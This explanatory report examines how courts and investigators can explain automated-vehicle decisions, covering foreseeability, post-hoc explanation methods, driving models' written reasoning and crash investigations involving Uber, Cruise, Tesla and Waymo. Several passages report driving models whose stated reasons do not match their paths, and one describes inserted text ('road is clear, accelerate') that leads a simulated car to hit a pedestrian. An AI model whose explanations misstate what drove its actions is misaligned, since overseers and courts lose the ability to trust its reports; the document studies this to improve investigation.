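If the driving log shows that the car estimated a 5% chance of the child entering the road and drove on, that estimate is evidence of the probability. By Kraus and colleagues' figures, even a 1.5% chance of a death would outweigh the burden of 28,000. The times when the car detected the ball and then the child show how long it had to respond. A tool such as soid, which answers counterfactual questions about the code, can show whether the software would have chosen to brake if the car had been going slower or had made a different prediction. A simulation would then be needed to show whether braking would have saved the child.

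None of this requires knowing the car's goal. The goal could matter to the burden because it may show what the car gained by not braking, but the planner's settings would show this more directly.

*Operational Agency* goes further and treats the system's predictions as a stand-in for foreseeability. On this view, data that a machine generates can give its developer constructive knowledge, meaning the law treats the developer as having known. This works well when the car predicted the danger, but the log contains no sign of foresight if the car predicted nothing, perhaps because its designers never trained it to connect balls with children. If courts relied only on the log, a company would face less risk of liability with a car that predicted less. The Restatement avoids this result because it also covers people who never noticed the risk, and a court can ask what a reasonable company's car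 would have predicted.

An explanation that a company produced before a crash is stronger evidence that the harm was foreseeable than one produced afterwards. Suppose engineers built a policy graph of their fleet and found that, like the first of the two example cars earlier, it failed to brake on 180 of every 1,000 approaches to a stop sign. If they released the next version without fixing this, they could not say the behaviour surprised them. An explanation produced after the crash may reveal the same pattern, but the company can reply that it only became visible in hindsight. The cyclist's lawyers would then have to show that reasonable testing would have revealed it.

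### Does an opaque system excuse its maker?

Legal writers disagree about what follows when nobody can predict a system's behavior in detail. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) finds that foreseeability is a prominent condition for every type of legal liability, because it reflects an ability to control what happens. If so, the less predictable a machine is, the harder it is to hold anyone liable for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* similarly concludes that the foreseeability requirement makes negligence hard to apply to people who use AI agents. But it also says that some of an agent's decisions are foreseeable, and predicts that negligence will become more relevant as the dangers become common knowledge.

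That argument is more convincing for users than for manufacturers, because a manufacturer can inspect the software, test it at a million simulated junctions or delay an update, and a robotaxi passenger can't do any of these.

On the other side, *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that erratic behaviour should not excuse an AI model or the people responsible for it, just as it doesn't excuse a person. It cites a case in which a man caused a fire and offered his lack of intelligence as a defence. The court held him to the standard of a reasonable person, who would have known of the danger and taken precautions. *Operational Agency* reaches a similar result by treating developers as if they knew what testing would have shown. It concludes that the harm was foreseeable in the case of a Cruise robotaxi that tried to pull over after a collision, whereas a safer design would have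 stayed where it was.

Much of the disagreement is about how precisely someone must foresee the harm. An engineer could predict that a car whose perception sometimes fails will eventually hit someone if it doesn't stop at stop signs, but not that a particular pattern of low sun and hedge would hide a particular cyclist. Zipursky reports that the Restatement's drafters avoided a foreseeability test for proximate cause partly because it is unclear what must be foreseen, by whom and when. They instead used a test based on the risks that made the conduct careless. Hitting a cyclist is one of the main risks of rolling through a stop sign, whatever caused the network to make that decision.

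For harms of this general kind, the network's opacity should therefore count against the company. A company that knows it can't predict its network in detail has more reason to test it, limit where it drives and add an independent check on the network's plans. If the company does none of this, it is careless to release the system, because the people who decide to do so can foresee that the system will sometimes surprise them.

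Testing can still miss very rare failures. If a fault causes one crash in 100 million miles, a company that tests its cars for 10 million miles has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Releasing the cars may then have been reasonable, and the injured person would need to rely on a form of liability that doesn't depend on carelessness.

A company's claim that it could not have foreseen a harm is much weaker after the first incident. Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 over robotaxis that drove into construction zones, so it could hardly call a later incident of the same kind unforeseeable. An explanation showing that the later incident had a new cause could still help the company, but only to argue that its earlier repair was reasonable.

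## Does an explanation report the real cause of the decision?

An explanation that attributes a crash to a new cause helps a company only if that cause is the real one. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it states what actually produced the decision. "The car slowed for the pedestrian" is plausible whenever a car slows near a pedestrian, but it is unfaithful if the car braked because its software mistook a shadow for an obstacle.

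On a passenger display, an occasional mistake of this kind does limited harm, although it may lead passengers to trust the car more than they should. In a dispute, people act on the explanation. A regulator who accepts the pedestrian story will leave the shadow fault in every car in the fleet, and a court may hold the wrong company responsible. The company supplying the explanation may also have a lot of money at stake.

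### Errors in post-hoc explanations

If a vehicle brakes for shadows but the analyst's predicates don't include them, no goal computed from a policy graph can involve shadows, and the explanation will attribute the braking to a pedestrian whenever the two appear together. The Barcelona team's reliability metric would not reveal this mistake, because something that merely accompanies the real cause can predict braking very well.

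Feature rankings also show association rather than cause, and they may describe a different model from the one driving the car. In the tests by Priyadershi and colleagues, SHAP ranked the inputs of a separate model that predicted how far the car's path would deviate. On new clips, that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the deviations, so even a perfect ranking of its inputs could miss most of what influenced the car's path.

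A causal diagram doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. The same researchers think their causal model missed rain, motion blur and the blocked sensor because these effects were smaller and had less data, and the model's statistical test was too weak to detect them. A company could present the missing arrow from rain as evidence that rain played no part in a crash, when it only means that the test didn't find an effect.

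### Do a driving model's words control the car?

Some newer systems use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, writes a short reason such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then produces a path. The written reason may not be an accurate record of the decision. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some of these systems derive the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text.

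*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), an early test, found that leaving the reasoning out of training barely changed a model's planning scores, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. The researchers proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't drive the plan. But the test compared models trained in different ways, so it can't show whether a particular model's planned path depends on the reasoning it wrote.

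To find out, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, kept the camera images fixed and edited the text. They measured how far the path moved, then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they also blanked the cameras. The average shifts, in metres, were:

| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
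|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

(The ORION figures come from a different dataset.)

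For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of normal text mattered more than its content. Rewriting the decision in ORION's text moved its path no more than a paraphrase did. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, but even the strongest edit had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. This comparison is harsh, because changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" shouldn't move a path very far, even in a model that follows its text exactly.

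Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited text with the path. When Alpamayo-1.5's text stated a left or right direction, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. For AutoVLA, the two matched in 66 of 74 scenes. The method, as described, doesn't account for bends in the road, so if a car moves slightly right on a road that curves left, its path could be counted as contradicting the text. But bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes, and at the median, Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only a centimetre apart.

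Investigators can't safely trust a model just because its words and driving usually agree. *VLADriveBench*, by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026), tested the ORION model in the CARLA driving simulator. ORION's stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down matched its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and distance. The researchers then inserted text that had accompanied braking at every step of a drive down an empty road. The text shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average.

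Shuffling the words of that text into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% of steps and 0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. ORION's text and driving agree because both depend on the same images. The text also affects the path, but in ways that have little to do with its meaning.

Alpamayo-1.5 scored lower on agreement, partly because its text kept calling for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl. But the text did affect its driving. On an empty road, text about a stopped car left it 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. When the researchers inserted "road is clear, accelerate", the car hit a simulated pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped without that text. The same words had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues warn that CARLA's images were unfamiliar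 to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely on the text more than it would on a real road.

By contrast, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a single-scene test of Alpamayo-1.5 in which contradictory reasons left the path unchanged. The text seems to control this model in some scenes but not others. A general finding about the model therefore can't show whether its text caused a particular crash, and an investigator would have to repeat the test on the data from that crash.

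Unusual events are especially difficult. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text responded properly in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but the two responded together, with the text accounting for the path, in only 4.6%. The paper's own model, trained for consistency, reached 7.6%, or five scenes compared with three. None of the models had seen generated images in training, so these figures probably understate how well they would respond to real hazards.

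That training rewarded agreement at five points, from the scene description to the path. On recorded drives in Germany, 61.4% of outputs were fully consistent after this training, compared with 43.4% for a version trained only on path accuracy. But Foutter and colleagues show only that a faithful text must be consistent, and they acknowledge that a consistent text can still be a rationalisation. Training for consistency could even make unfaithful text harder to detect, because it removes the contradictions that would reveal it. The runtime check in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which compares a car's reasoning with its path, has the same limit. It could catch a car that accelerates after stating a plan to yield, but not one like ORION.

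An explanation and the vehicle's path can also agree closely because the same disturbance affects both. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 in about 18,000 trials under eight conditions, including sensor noise and dense fog. Priyadershi and colleagues cite its correlation of 0.99 between consistent reasoning and safe paths. Fog could contribute to this correlation by degrading both the reasoning and the path, without either one affecting the other.

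A faithful text can still describe the road incorrectly. According to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), fewer than half of one driving model's texts matched the scene, and in the Alpamayo models a wrong text can lead to a wrong plan. If a text mentions a vehicle entering from the right when none was there, and the car no longer swerves once that sentence is removed, the false sentence helped cause the swerve. An investigator who dismissed the sentence as an error would lose important evidence of why the car swerved.

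### Simulating alternative histories

One way to get closer to causes is to rerun the event with variations. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method that does this in three steps. Suppose a vehicle cuts in front of a driverless car and slows down, and the driverless car changes lanes.

1. **Roll back.** CEMA returns the simulation to a moment before the lane change.
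2. **Simulate.** It plays the scene forward 100 times. The other vehicles behave differently each time, in proportion to how likely each behaviour is. Say the car changes lanes in 60 of these histories and stays put in 40.
3. **Compare.** For an intent-based explanation, CEMA compares the average outcomes of the two groups. If the trip takes 40 seconds with the lane change and 45 without, the change saves five seconds. For a mechanistic explanation, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what other vehicles did. If the vehicle ahead slowed down in 54 of the 60 histories but in only 8 of the 40, slowing gets a large weight.

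In the actual test of this scenario, CEMA explained that the lane change would reduce the time to the goal and that the vehicle ahead would be slower. Its explanations matched those of experts in all four scenarios tested. CEMA identified the same main causes when the researchers increased traffic to 20 vehicles, used far fewer simulations, or made predictions about other vehicles less accurate. In a study with 200 people, CEMA's explanations scored at least as well as the best human-written ones, but this is evidence only that they are plausible.

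CEMA was tested on IGP2, a planner that already simulates possible futures to choose a path, so CEMA could use the planner's own model. An investigator may not have that advantage. An end-to-end network has no such model, so someone would have to build a simulator and run the network inside it. If they replaced the network with simpler software, CEMA would explain that software's decisions instead of the network's.

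CEMA also measures how strongly a factor correlates with the action across the simulated histories, without changing one factor at a time. If the other vehicle slows only when it is about to turn right, slowing and turning will both look important. The intent-based ranking sorts the raw differences in outcome by size, even though they are in different units. Expressing the five seconds as 0.08 minutes could therefore move saving time below a small change in steering.

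### Which obstacles caused the crash?

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, change the scene directly. They start from a simulated crash on a track full of obstacles and look for two kinds of explanation:

- A **sufficient explanation** is a smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash when everything else is gone.
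- A **necessary explanation** is a smallest set whose removal from the full scene prevents that crash.

In one example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain, but removing both 1 and 3 does. A court that asked only whether the crash would have happened without obstacle 3 would wrongly conclude that obstacle 3 played no part.

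With 19 obstacles there are more than 500,000 possible sets, so the researchers use a shortcut to find a necessary explanation. They remove 50 random groups of obstacles, rerun the simulation each time, and keep the smallest groups that changed the outcome. Each obstacle scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest group containing it, so obstacles 1 and 3 would each score 1/2. The algorithm then removes obstacles in order of score until the outcome changes, and checks whether removing only some of them would have been enough.

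In two driving simulators, this method took fewer runs than an exhaustive search in every setting. It needed 52 runs instead of 161 on the easiest track, and 2,305 instead of 3,169 on the hardest. The researchers also used the results to look for a similar scene in which the car passes safely. In the simpler simulator, both their search and a random search always found one, but their search usually needed smaller changes to the scene. In the more realistic simulator, their search succeeded more often than either comparison method.

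The method treats the driving software as a black box, so it works on neural networks. But it assumes that an investigator can rerun the software, that nothing except the scene affects the result, and that removing one obstacle leaves the others where they are. The last assumption can fail in real traffic, because a pedestrian might have crossed somewhere else if a truck hadn't been parked there. The method also defines "prevents" narrowly. If the car misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 9 instead, the explanation still counts as valid because the outcome has changed.

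The choice of what to remove matters even more. In the stop-sign crash, removing the hedge might save the cyclist, which would make the hedge a necessary explanation. If the analysis only tests removing objects in the scene, it can identify the hedge or the low sun as a cause, but never the car's failure to stop.

### One hard stop, four explanations

Policy graphs give the analyst at least as much freedom. Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of a driverless car, which brakes hard and is hit from behind. The fleet's recordings contain 20 moments in the same state, with one vehicle cutting in ahead and another close behind. The driverless car braked hard in 16 of them and steered out of danger in the other four.

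An analyst begins with one goal, completing a lane change, which has an intention value of 0.30 in this state. They then try other goals and thresholds:

| Goals on the list | Threshold | Highest intention value | How the hard stop reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the lane change | 0.50 | 0.30 | Unintentional |
| Complete the lane change; avoid a collision ahead | 0.50 | 0.80 | Deliberate, for safety |
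| Complete the lane change; avoid a collision ahead | 0.85 | 0.80 | Unintentional |
| Complete the lane change; get hit from behind | 0.50 | 0.80 | Deliberate, to cause a crash |

The recordings are the same in every row. "Avoid a collision ahead" means braking hard when a vehicle cuts in, and "get hit from behind" means braking hard when a vehicle is close behind. Both vehicles were present all 20 times, so both goals score 16/20. The company would naturally choose the second row, which is also the kind of explanation Montese suggests for a similar stop. That explanation may well be correct, but its score would be just as high if the car had never detected the other vehicle and had braked for its shadow.

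A company could also try several explanation methods and submit only the result it liked best. It might calculate each result honestly, but the court would never learn about the others.

### Tests that would expose the wrong explanation

The analyst should set the goals and the threshold beforehand, as in a compliance audit, but should also choose the method in advance. Reporting the results at other thresholds would show that the reading in the third row depends on the threshold, since it reverses above 0.80. But neither safeguard can show whether the goal was safety or a staged crash, because both goals predict the same braking.

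To tell these explanations apart, an investigator has to change the scene and rerun the car's own software. If the car still brakes hard after the investigator erases the vehicle that cut in, the safety explanation is probably wrong. If it stops braking hard only when the investigator erases the car behind, the investigator should take the sinister explanation seriously. If neither change affects the braking, the investigator should look for another cause, such as the shadow.

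Manalu and colleagues showed that this kind of editing is feasible on real camera footage. When they erased objects that models had named in their reasoning, the new text always dropped the erased object, but the path didn't always follow the new text. They had to reject flawed edits, such as images in which a vehicle was gone but the red glow of its tail lights remained.

The rerun needs controls too. Feeding the original data back in should reproduce the original braking. Nguyen and colleagues ran the equivalent check for text by reinserting each model's own words, and the path didn't change at all. Erasing something irrelevant, such as a car parked on the far side of the road, shouldn't change the braking either. If it does, the car may be reacting to the editing itself. For a model that writes out its reasons, the investigator can shuffle the words, as with ORION, to see whether their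 meaning affects the decision.

None of these tests shows how often an explanation method is wrong. To measure this, an examiner could plant known faults in the software or the sensor data and count how many the method identifies. The diagnosis test by Priyadershi and colleagues came close to this, and the method did no better than guesswork. A method with that record may still suggest where to look, but its output is very weak evidence of what caused a single crash.

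Reruns require the exact software version and sensor data from before the braking began. If the software involves any randomness, one rerun isn't enough. Suppose the car brakes hard in 90 of 100 reruns with the other vehicle present and in 12 of 100 without it. An expert could then testify that the vehicle's presence made hard braking 78 percentage points more likely, without claiming that the car intended anything.

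## What have real crash investigations and trials relied on?

In the best-documented crashes so far, investigators explained what an automated car did mainly by reading its driving log and questioning the company that built it. How much they could explain depended on who held the log and how much of it the holder shared.

### Tempe, 2018: a misclassified pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's ADS was driving, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

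The NTSB (National Transportation Safety Board), a US agency that investigates accidents in order to prevent more of them, got most of its evidence from Uber. The company supplied data and video for the whole trip, including a playback of what the sensors had registered. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own modules, which saved 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. Investigators checked that the two sources agreed on the car's motion. They had no such check on how the software had interpreted Herzberg, because only Uber's log recorded that:

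| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
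| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but didn't recognize that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and so treated her as a new object. It also predicted movement partly from the typical goal of each kind of road user, and it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

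The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not respond for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

This design choice probably made the impact much worse. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Police estimated the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at far less than the actual 39 mph.

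Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. This is an intent-based explanation from the people who chose the design.

The investigation also used counterfactuals. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking switched on and varied how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

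Both companies had a reason to want these results. Volvo's simulation also assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, roughly the top speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians.

### How the Tempe investigators assigned blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It found that her phone had distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

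In the findings, the software's failings are a risk that Uber had not managed. This makes sense because a test vehicle is expected to make mistakes, so the important question was what would protect the public when it did. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, stopped putting a second operator in the car, and rarely reviewed the video of its operators. An investigator could have explained every line of the classification log without learning any of this.

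Unlike a robotaxi, this car had a human whom investigators could question. Vasquez told them she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes, and phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

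Video was also easy to misread. Herzberg becomes visible on the dashboard camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably further. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case for possible charges, concluded that the video was probably misleading and recommended that an expert work out what someone in the driver's seat would have seen.

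In the same one-page letter, Polk wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave no reasons, and the NTSB had not yet published its final report. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued at sentencing that Uber should share the blame, but the plea meant no jury considered the argument. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. The log showed what the software did, but no trial tested whether Uber was negligent in putting it on the road.

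### San Francisco, 2023: what Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph and stopped. It then pulled over at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries.

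Cruise held the driving log and chose who would interpret it. It hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators.

According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before hitting her. Carrier Management (2024) reports that after the impact, the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own location wrong. The software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

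The goal of this manoeuvre was harmless, since a car should usually get out of traffic after a minor side impact. A policy graph could correctly report the intention to pull over, but that wouldn't help investigators find the fault, which was that the software had lost track of a person under the car. It would be more useful to ask whether the car would have stayed put if it had registered a frontal impact. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled its software in November 2023 because it could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still.

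Outsiders can follow Exponent's explanation but can't fully check it. Koopman (2024), who studied the crash using the published reports, describes a 109-page legal report and an 86-page technical analysis with redactions. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the redactions cover whole paragraphs, figures and even acronyms, and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. These points don't show that the analysis is wrong, but a court would want an opposing expert to have the full data.

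In early messages to some regulators, Cruise wrote that its car had stopped after hitting the woman but didn't mention that the car had dragged her, according to Fortune (2024). The next day, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event in meetings with officials. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that transmission problems prevented some officials from seeing the dragging, and that the staff didn't mention it aloud.

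California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise itself said one reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, but federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise admitted submitting the false report and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. The relevant intent was the company's, and prosecutors could establish it from what Cruise had written and what it already knew.

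### Florida, 2025: driver assistance on trial

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the human remains the driver and must supervise it at all times. A jury can therefore divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer, which it can't do with an empty robotaxi.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the trade site Electrek.

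The fullest account of the dispute over the crash data is Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025). It is openly hostile to Tesla and relies on Electrek's reading of the trial transcripts. It describes the following sequence:

1. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car uploaded a file of video and vehicle data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy.
2. A police investigator asked for data. He testified that Tesla's lawyer told him what to put in his request. He received call logs and an owner's manual, but not the crash file.
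3. Police took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where technicians told them that the data was corrupted.
4. Tesla told the plaintiffs that the file didn't exist.
5. Forensic experts examined the computer and found traces of the upload, and Tesla then admitted that it had the data.

The plaintiffs' lawyer told the court that Tesla had used the file in its own analysis of the crash. He said the file showed the car's speed, that Autopilot was engaged, and that McGee's hands were off the wheel. Nobody needed a sophisticated explanation method to establish these simple facts, but the file was difficult to get.

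To assign Tesla 33% of the blame, the jury had to judge the product and what Tesla had led drivers to expect from it, which it could not have done from any log. The same issue arose in a California lawsuit over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed fraud claims based partly on Elon Musk's public statements. Tesla settled before trial, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Buiten and colleagues call this kind of evidence a second-order explanation.

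The Florida trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The verdict still stood in early September, when 凤凰网 described it as the one exception to Tesla's practice of settling fatal cases before they reached a jury.

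Recorded data matters even when the driver can describe the crash, as a case in Texas shows. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road near Houston and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the driver told the sheriff's office an automated system had been engaged. The NTSB later found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Both accounts could be true, and the data doesn't show whether he meant to press the brake instead.

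### Santa Monica, 2026: a simulated human driver

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings based on video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. The school's video is valuable because Waymo did not create it.

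Early reports, including The Washington Times (2026), said the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The video changed that account. According to the NTSB, she got out of the last of five cars queued at a stop sign and crossed quickly between her car and the SUV in front of it. The robotaxi was passing a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time, which matters when judging whether it should have expected a child.

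The robotaxi had been travelling at 17 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it had probably been speeding, because the limit beside the school is 15 mph. The NTSB places the impact about 40 feet past the end of that zone, where the limit is 25 mph. A car covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds at 17 mph, so whether the robotaxi was speeding depends on exactly when it reached that speed. Investigators should be able to determine this from Waymo's log, without an explanation of the car's decisions.

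Waymo wrote in a blog post that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so that driver's collision would have had more than five times as much energy.

This counterfactual is relevant and may well be right about reaction times, but it compares only the responses after the child appeared. The simulated human was in the same situation as the robotaxi, so it presumably also approached at 17 mph. A careful driver might have passed the queue at 10 mph. The choice of human model also matters, since the two benchmark drivers that Olleja and colleagues tested often responded very differently to the same incident. The NTSB's preliminary findings include neither an impact speed nor a comparison with a human, and the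 agency had not yet determined the cause.

NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation five days after the crash. Waymo had told the agency about the collision on the day it happened and filed the required report on the 28th.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo's whole fleet with human drivers. They read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The researchers work for an institute funded by insurers, so the result doesn't depend on Waymo's judgement of its own crashes, although some of the mileage data came from Waymo. The comparison is good evidence that the cars are safer overall, but it can't show whether a particular car passed a school too fast.

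### School buses: did the repair work?

NHTSA's other major Waymo investigation concerns cars that repeatedly passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Waymo filed a software recall in December 2025 and told NHTSA it had already finished updating the cars on 17 November.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

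The dates of the incidents were enough to cast doubt on the repair. The fact that most incidents came after the repair doesn't prove that it failed, because the number also depends on how far the fleet drove before and after it and how many school buses the cars encountered. NHTSA will now examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Explanations could help with the second question by showing whether the original fault remains or the cars have a different one.

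### What recorders must store

Tempe investigators had far more data than the law requires a car to keep. Most cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when it detects a crash. US rules do not require a recorder, but any recorder fitted must save the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. It must also save the change in speed during the crash and some data on seat belts and air bags. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule extending the period before the crash to 20 seconds, at ten readings a second, and initially gave manufacturers until September 2027 to comply. UN Regulation No. 160 and the Chinese standard GB 39732-2020 set broadly similar requirements.

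The US minimum would have been of little use in Tempe. A five-second recording would have missed the first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact. The recorder might not have saved anything, because the rule's trigger is met when an air bag deploys or the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds. The air bags did not deploy. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and was still travelling at 37 mph 0.7 seconds later.

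Automated-driving recorders, by contrast, are mainly meant to show whether the human or the system was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping, requires the car to log when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) reports that German law also requires a record of when an automated function is switched on or off, and that Chinese road-testing rules require a data recorder and remote monitoring.

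China's standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. It goes further than the UN's lane-keeping rule by requiring collision records to include data on the car's surroundings. The United States has no equivalent federal standard and relies on crash reports from companies, although California requires driverless cars to keep 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision.

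Most explanation methods need information that these minimum requirements leave out:

| Information | Needed for | US event data recorder | UN lane-keeping recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and braking | Checking a traffic rule | Yes | No |
| Whether the system was driving | Deciding who was responsible | No | Yes |
| What the software detected and predicted | Mechanistic explanations; soid | No | No |
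| Raw sensor data | Rerunning a neural network | No | No |
| Software version | Any rerun | No | Yes, but not the software itself |
| Thousands of ordinary drives | A policy graph | No | No |

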